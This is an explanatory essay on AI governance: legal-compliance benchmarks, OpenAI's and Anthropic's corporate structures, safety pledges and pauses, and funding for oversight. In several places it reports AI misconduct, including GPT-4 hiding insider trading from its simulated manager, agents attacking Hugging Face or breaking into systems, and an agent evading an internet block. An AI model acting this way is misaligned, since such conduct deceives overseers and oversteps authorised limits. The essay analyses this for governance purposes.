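Researchers have only begun to measure whether AI agents obey the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives agents harmless requests that they can carry out either legally or illegally, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. It compares each action with a list of requirements drawn from EU legislation, and also tests whether agents behave better when their instructions include the relevant law and tell them to comply.

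*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) converts regulations into rules that a computer can check, and examines every step an agent takes, not just the result. It also puts agents under pressure, for example by claiming authority or urgency. Under combined pressure, agents built on GPT-4o completed 96.8% of their tasks but had a compliance rate of only 38.5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a customer who looked only at finished work could miss most of the violations.

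High grades on law exams don't prove that a system will obey the law. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, which Kolt and colleagues cite, GPT-4, playing a stock trader, traded on inside information and hid this from its simulated manager. Developers could also train a system to pass legal tests while it breaks the law in ways that are harder to detect.

### What lawyers and engineers need from each other

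A statute requiring government AI agents to obey the law would be hard to enforce without a reliable test of whether they do. Engineers can't design that test alone, because they need to know how much disobedience is acceptable, and even a low failure rate produces many violations when agents are widely used. One proposal in the workshop proceedings would classify an AI system as unreasonable if it caused injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same work.

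Designing AI systems to obey the law perfectly could also be a mistake. Legislators write many laws expecting people to break them occasionally and the police to overlook it. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, for example, would take longer to get a dying passenger to hospital. If AI systems always obeyed every law, legislators might need to rewrite some laws.

Other laws depend on what a person intended. Fraud, for example, requires an intent to deceive, and it isn't clear what that means for a language model. Computer scientists might find a measurable equivalent, but judges would have to accept it. Engineers also need lawyers to track changes in the law, since a system trained on outdated statutes may violate current ones.

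Liability can connect the two kinds of work. A developer that has to pay for its agents' crimes has a reason to fund research on preventing them, and a good test of legal compliance would help a jury decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Kolt and colleagues insist that building a system to obey the law shouldn't excuse its developer when the system breaks it.

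## Company structures and voluntary commitments

Courts, auditors and registers put outside pressure on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to bind themselves by building a public purpose into their legal structures and publishing promises about how they will behave. How firmly a purpose binds a company depends on who can enforce or change it.

### Four legal forms

A *nonprofit* has no owners, and its directors must pursue its stated purpose. It can control an ordinary business if it has the power to appoint that business's directors.

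In a *capped-profit* company, investors accept a limit on their earnings, and anything above the limit goes to the nonprofit that controls the company. Suppose someone invests $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment. If the stake pays out $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $2 billion.

A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by what the company does. They decide how much weight to give each.

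A company can give a *trust* the right to elect some of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason to put profit first.

| Form | Who can enforce the purpose | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit control** | The state attorney general; donors and the public rarely can | The nonprofit's board, if the assets stay devoted to charity |
| **Capped profit** | The nonprofit, under its contracts with investors | The nonprofit and the investors, by agreement |
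| **Public benefit corporation** | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | The board and a majority of shareholder votes |
| **Trust that elects directors** | The trustees, by replacing directors | Whoever the company's rules name, such as a large majority of shareholders |

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, an investor with about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, could sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. Many funds could afford this, but shareholders seldom object to decisions that increase their returns. People harmed by a model can't use this right and have to rely on ordinary liability law.

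### OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that intended to share its findings freely. To pay for computing power, it set up a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 and limited first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

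On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this and owed investors no duty to raise profits. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's survival. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts.

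The board legally controlled the company, but the employees could quit and Microsoft supplied the computers. The directors explained very little to staff or the public, and their complaint was about Altman's honesty, not a dangerous model. A board with a clear safety case might have kept more of the staff on its side, so the episode doesn't prove that nonprofit control always fails.

Investors then gained more influence over OpenAI's structure. In late 2024 they supplied $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

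In October 2025 it completed a *recapitalisation*, which means exchanging one set of ownership rights for another. The business became a public benefit corporation with no profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft about 27%. Neither attorney general objected, but they set conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
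- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who wasn't also on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

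California Attorney General Rob Bonta also secured a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

On safety, these conditions are stricter than ordinary Delaware law, which would let directors balance the mission against profit. They also have an enforcer that owns no shares in the company. But most of the people who apply them day to day also run the business. In *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), critics of the company point out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second independent director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. To stop something, he and Kolter would need four of the other nine directors to agree.

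The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of share, which lets it choose the company's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share offering in June 2026, and Bracy wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at the arrangement before the sale. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement should its structure put investors off.

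Private enforcement has achieved little so far. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. His lawyer plans to appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI violated its charitable purpose. For now, the attorneys general are the only outsiders well placed to pursue that question.

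### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its original charter committed it to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026).

In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would gradually gain the right to elect most of the board. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who worked on the Trust described it as "a kind of modest experiment". A large enough majority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, and the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic hadn't published the details,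 so outsiders couldn't tell whether the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. Anthropic's prospectus, published that autumn, gave more detail on how the arrangement works. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it could elect directors who would.

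The prospectus also disclosed a rival source of power, a single share that the seven co-founders hold jointly and that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Anthropic's first draft had no such share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared seven versions. A later draft added it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the other stockholders' votes.

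Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders or the Trust. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees' votes on such questions depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This should give more weight to people who care about more than the share price. Still, the founders, who run the company, hold much of the power to override the trustees who are supposed to check them.

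Founder control has no fixed end date. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board will then divide into three groups elected in different years, which makes a quick takeover harder.

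The two companies have made opposite choices about expertise. Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers, but they are a small minority on the Foundation's board. At Anthropic, the Trust elects a majority of the board, but the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of Novartis, a drug company, and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Zvi thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Such directors may be good at noticing that a company is badly run but less able to challenge engineers who say a model is safe.

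### Promises about conduct

A legal structure determines who makes decisions but not what they should do when a model turns out to be dangerous, so developers publish *safety frameworks* to cover that. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards the developer will put in place before a model crosses it.

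In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model), where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

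The researchers could only give credit for what companies had disclosed. A developer that had excellent security but didn't discuss it publicly would score badly, so the figures probably understate how much work companies had done. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they can't check.

Keeping a commitment also matters less if the commitment is weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on these criteria.

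California's SB 53 makes these promises partly enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state can punish a developer for ignoring its framework, but the developer can still replace it with a weaker one if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

### A pledge withdrawn, and the pauses that followed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise of this kind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes the policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models become more dangerous than the safeguards can handle. At the time, investors valued the company at about $4 billion.

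In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and withdrew that pledge. It would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By May investors valued the company at $965 billion.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the careful one loses influence and the world may be no safer. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. But if every developer's promise depends on what its rivals do, one careless company can free all the others from their promises.

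Within months, both companies did slow some of their work.

| Made public in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18 August** | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| **31 August** | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests |
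| **By 25 September** | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training had got around a block on internet access |
| **28 September** | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits |

These pauses are better evidence than a written promise because they interrupted real work at companies in a close race, but they are still limited evidence. All but the last followed an actual breach of outside systems or internal controls, so continuing unchanged would have brought legal and political risks. The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only a few weeks after the date it had planned for the version it shelved.

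On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the whole industry to slow down together. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release didn't contradict his call for a joint slowdown, but it shows how little the call changed on its own.

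When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised, without that condition, that the company would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, and would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). By Zvi's reading, however, Anthropic's prospectus told investors that the company wouldn't slow down alone.

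### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In Amodei's essay, Anthropic agreed to take one step regardless of what its rivals did: letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company could fill a gap left by testing before release. SecureBio, for example, had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and examine models that the company uses but never sells. How much this achieves would depend on terms the companies control, such as who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether the company can remove them after an unwelcome finding.

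On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It asks for four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
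4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six auditors could use six different standards.

On 3 December officials met the companies and announced dates for the next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by the end of December 2026. They also committed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

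If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors a year before Illinois starts requiring them. Voluntary schemes have the advantage that they can begin without waiting for a legislature. But a company that misses a date under the accord faces no penalty, and the public may not find out what the auditor concluded.

### Does self-binding last when it becomes expensive?

The best evidence that a company can keep a voluntary commitment under pressure comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on how the department could use Claude, even though it lost the contract as a result. No accident had forced it to take this position, and giving in would have been easier. The promise was also specific, so everyone could see whether the company had kept it.

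OpenAI's pauses support the same reading, but less strongly. Its investors didn't seem to mind them much. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in mid-November, up from $852 billion in March. The valuation might have been higher without the pauses, but restraint on this scale clearly didn't stop it from rising.

What happened when larger sums were at stake supports the more sceptical reading. OpenAI kept its profit cap until investors made conversion a condition of funding. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause once it was close to the front of the race, when a pause would have mattered most. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic did so because it expected the pledge to bind soon or because it had concluded that the pledge was a bad rule.

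A pause of a year or two would be a much harder test than one of two weeks. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within 12 months, nearly all for computing. That is about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but customers would gradually leave for newer ones.

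Anthropic could afford to stop for a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the public offering brought in about $79 billion more. The total is three times what it owes over the following 12 months. The main pressure to continue would come from rivals, and from employees and investors whose shares would lose value.

Such pressure defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, the one time a mission-driven board openly defied a company's managers, staff and investors together. The other promises that held were ones the managers wanted to keep. Anthropic's founders may continue to want to keep theirs, in which case the Trust will have little to do. The Trust's directors gained a majority on the board only in April 2026, so outsiders have had little chance to see whether they would overrule the founders, or whether the founders and employees would let them.

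## Who pays for oversight and safety research

Evaluators and regulators need funding to check a company's promises, and few of the people they protect provide it. If a model could help hackers shut down a hospital, every patient there would benefit from a good safety test, but hardly any would have heard of the organisation that ran it.

### Why the market pays too little

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep people from benefiting. A published method for catching deceptive AI models is an example. Any developer can use it, and the public is safer whether or not it helped pay for the research.

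Suppose, with invented figures, that developing a safety method costs $30 million. It would save each of five developers $10 million in accidents and spare the public $200 million of harm. No developer would pay for it alone, because that would mean spending $30 million to save $10 million. The five could split the cost equally and each gain $4 million, but each would do better if the other four paid.

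An agreement among the developers would solve that problem, but they would still have no reason to fund a method that cost more than it saved them. If the method cost $60 million, they would save only $50 million between them, even though it would be worth far more than $60 million to society.

The market pays for some safety research. Customers notice when a model is unreliable, so developers pay to fix it. They have less reason to pay for work on harm to outsiders or on dangers that may be years away. They also have a reason not to fund oversight, because its findings can cost them money.

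That leaves four main sources of funds, which have different weaknesses.

| Source | Scale | Speed | Durability | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government budgets** | Potentially very large, but small so far | Slow | Depends on politics | High, unless officials put the industry's growth first |
| **Foundations** | Medium | Fast | Depends on a few donors | High, unless their wealth is in AI shares |
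| **Developers' own money** | Potentially the largest | Fast | Depends on goodwill and share prices | Low, unless someone else chooses the recipients |
| **Compulsory levies** | Grows with the industry | Slow to set up, then automatic | High while the industry prospers | Depends on who sets the terms |

### Government budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, advises officials and funds outside research. Its budget is between eight and nine times that of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is less than the tenfold gap people often claim. The British institute has put its budget at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. In a letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups gave the American centre's 2026 allocation as $10 million. The centre's parent agency,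 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave $11 million in slides presented in June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

The American funding is also not guaranteed. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress wrote "up to $10,000,000", which sets only a maximum.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $28 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, which would reduce the ratio to about three to one. The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that drop comes from ending projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST would lose 28% even if those projects were excluded. The centre could have more money but fewer NIST laboratories and experts to draw on.

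Government budgeting is also slow. In June 2026, Congress was still considering the budget for the fiscal year starting that October, and NIST was already turning to the next one. An official who discovers a new danger may have to wait more than a year for money to study it, and developers can release several generations of models in that time.

The European AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission. They enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and promote the use of AI in Europe. Because they do both, and their costs fall within the Commission's wider budget, the office's funding is hard to compare with that of either institute. In 2025 the Commission also offered about €9 million for outside contractors to help it assess the most serious risks.

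### Foundations

Coefficient Giving has made more than 570 grants through its fund for transformative AI, supporting technical research, policy work, training and new organisations. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

A foundation can pay for expertise before anyone knows when it will be useful. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked Redwood Research to help investigate. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood could start quickly because it already had the staff.

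Ten other foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have formed a coalition called Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation lists the coalition's five areas as democracy, education, culture, work and security. If the money were divided equally, security would get $20 million a year, and that area also covers matters such as automated credit decisions. The coalition therefore adds much less than $500 million to research on frontier models.

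Foundation money can also vanish. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. His exchange, FTX, failed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

### Developers' own money

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That stake makes the Foundation the largest US charity by estimated assets.

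The OpenAI Foundation's actual giving started small, at $7.6 million in 2024. That included $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of this went to what the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes as unrestricted grants to community groups, which may do a lot of good but don't pay anyone to examine frontier models.

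In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it had already pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, but without a time frame. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. So the Foundation seems to be keeping its short-term promise.

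Safety gets only part of this money. The Foundation's first $100 million of life-science grants came before its resilience programme took shape, as the programme's head, Zaremba, explains in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers model safety, but also younger users' safety and preparation for natural epidemics. In October the Foundation gave another $50 million to 163 community groups, listed in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

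A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation. Its shares are also hard to sell quickly because OpenAI is unlisted.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add 2% each time the company's value grows by half. Cyprus Mail's *Musk pledges $18bn in SpaceX shares to US children* (2026) puts the initial stake at around $54 billion. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so researchers who sought money from it would be asking Anthropic, even if their work criticised the company.

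A company can reduce this conflict by letting someone else choose the recipients. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, this was roughly a fifth of the fund's total, and OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects received grants. The separation isn't complete, because Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is one of the fund's advisers, according to the British government's announcement of the fund.

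OpenAI funded 14 policy projects in August and chose the recipients itself. In *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, Chalfant (2026) reports that the projects include work by the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the organisations independent and invites them to challenge its ideas. They may well do so, but some of the think tanks that legislators consult on how to tax or regulate AI will have taken OpenAI's money.

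Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, as Anthropic did in November. Stan points out that independent scrutiny would then also depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. If those prices crashed, evaluators could lose funding just as developers came under the most pressure to cut costs.

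### How the total compares with spending on AI

| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Security Institute** | $88 million a year | Testing, research and grants |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | $11 million a year | Testing and standards |
| **Humanity AI** | $100 million a year on average | Five areas, mostly outside frontier safety |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | $1 billion approved in eight months | Disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community groups |

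These add up to about $1.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It therefore spent about $21 billion in three months, or $227 million a day, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay. At that rate, the $1.2 billion would cover OpenAI's costs for a little over five days, and the two public institutes' combined budgets would cover less than 11 hours.

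The comparison leaves out Coefficient Giving, the European AI Office, universities and other countries' institutes. It also omits the developers' own safety teams, which may cost more than everything in the table. OpenAI's costs include running its models for customers as well as building new ones, and OpenAI is only one developer.

Even an exact ratio couldn't show how much society should spend, because oversight doesn't need to cost as much as the industry it oversees. The right amount depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent. The American centre is small, which suggests that its next few million dollars could still buy something useful.

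### Levies and user fees

A levy would make developers pay without letting them decide who gets the money. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of annual revenue would raise $100 million a year, slightly more than the British institute's budget and nine times the American centre's. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to slightly more than $100 billion a year.

The levy would cost each company little. OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so it would pay $105 million. That would add about a quarter of 1% to the $40 billion of cash it expects to burn that year.

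The choice of what to tax matters more than the rate. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, but caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide profit. A company losing money, as OpenAI is, would pay nothing under that formula. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem, but it would miss models that a company uses only internally. A levy on computing power would cover those too, though officials would have to measure how much each company uses.

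**Drug approval** is the best-studied precedent. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and the fee for a full application is about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. They pay whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion.

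Both findings could be right, since a system can save lives overall while rushing some decisions. Neither study shows that reviewers favoured companies because those companies paid. The danger Carpenter and colleagues found came from the deadlines attached to the money. An AI levy could avoid that danger if legislators set the regulator's goals without negotiating them with developers.

Bank supervision shows a more direct conflict of interest. American savings banks paid their regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and could switch to a different one by changing their charters. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. A Senate investigation later found that examiners had identified serious problems at the bank for years, but the office hadn't forced it to fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

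Frontier developers couldn't switch regulators under a compulsory national levy. But with so few companies paying, one of them could supply more than half the money. The regulator would be safer if the government replaced the lost money when a large payer shrank or left.

### Paying for protection first

Funders can also influence which technologies arrive first. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the idea that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised a related idea called *d/acc*, short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He emphasises building defences more than restricting other work, and wants the defences to leave power widely spread.

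If AI makes a certain kind of cyberattack easy in two years and a defence takes three, people will be exposed for a year. Funding that brings only the defence forward by a year would close that gap, but funding that brings both the attack and the defence forward by a year would leave the gap as long as before and make the attacks start sooner.

Developers have begun to fund such defences. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The offer includes AI tools, training and technical help, so it may cost OpenAI less than $1 billion. The company also gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model to help prevent epidemics, an approach that OpenAI's *Strengthening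 societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as "defensive acceleration".

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a more ambitious programme, Safeguarded AI. In its original design, an AI system submits each plan with a mathematical proof that the plan stays within set limits. A simpler program checks the proof before anyone acts on the plan. This partly avoids Großmann's objection that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, because the checker only has to verify the proof. But the proof relies on a mathematical model of the world, and a dangerous plan could still pass if that model leaves out something important.

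The main difficulty with this approach is telling defence from attack. A tool that finds software flaws helps a hospital repair its computers and a criminal break into them. Who gets the tool first may matter more than what its funders intended.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

Unlike a grant, a prize pays only for success. Prizes work best when a funder can describe what it wants but doesn't know who can make it. Suppose a government offers $100 million for a device that reliably measures how much computing power a data centre has used to train AI. Each team would have to spend $15 million for a 20% chance of success, and successful teams would share the prize.

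With three teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% (1 − 0.8³), so each team can expect to win about $16 million and has a reason to enter. A fourth team would reduce the expected winnings to just under $15 million each, so it would stay out. If every team fails, the government pays nothing but has no device. A larger prize would attract more teams and improve the odds that at least one succeeds.

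In an *advance purchase commitment*, the funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that companies make too little of. Donors committed $1.5 billion this way to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those vaccines were already in late development, so the promise probably did more to expand supply than to prompt new research.

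A government could use the same method to buy secure chips or screening equipment for laboratories that make DNA. It would work much less well for alignment, because nobody can write a complete specification of an aligned system. A prize for passing an honesty test would also reward dishonest systems that pass it. Early research with no clear end product still needs grants.

### Whose priorities the money serves

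Coefficient Giving concentrates on catastrophic risk, while Humanity AI puts more emphasis on workers, artists and democracy, and voters chose neither set of priorities. When a few donors pay for most of a field, researchers have a reason to study what those donors care about and to avoid criticising them. More funders would help, but only if their wealth didn't all come from the same companies.

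Governments also attach priorities to their money. According to NIST's budget slides, the American centre's extra $17 million would both pay for testing and promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance". A centre with both tasks may hesitate to publish a damaging result about an American model. Voters can at least remove the politicians who set those priorities, but not a foundation's board.

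Funding for safety research can also speed up the technology that worries its donors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, partly to influence the laboratory's approach to safety. OpenAI later became one of the leading AI developers. Researchers who hoped to make AI systems follow human wishes also helped develop training from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

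Neither example proves that the money did net harm. OpenAI had much richer backers, and a model that ignores its users' wishes has its own dangers. But both examples show why a funder should ask how much a project would help developers build more powerful systems, not only whether its researchers call it safety research. Work that tests models or checks companies' claims carries less of this risk than work that makes models more useful, and developers have less reason to pay for it themselves.

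## Sharing the gains from transformative AI

A developer could build a safe system, satisfy every auditor and still keep nearly all the profit. Some philosophers think this would wrong everyone left out. Economists, companies and politicians have proposed several ways to prevent it.

### Does everyone have a claim?

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Most doctors learned of forceps only after Jan Palfijn, who had invented a similar device himself, published his design in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent for free. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives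 in the United States alone.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses these cases to introduce its claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. The claim requires that people receive something, such as a service or money, and not just the chance to buy something. The shares need not be equal, and inventors may earn more than others. The claim rules out only an exclusive right to the benefits.

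The contrast is less helpful for AI than it looks. Volvo gave up royalties on one part of a car, whereas a developer that gave away its models would be giving away its main product. AI models could also help someone make a weapon, which a seat-belt design can't. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers of dangerous technology may have to share services instead of knowledge.

They offer five arguments, each with a different weak point.

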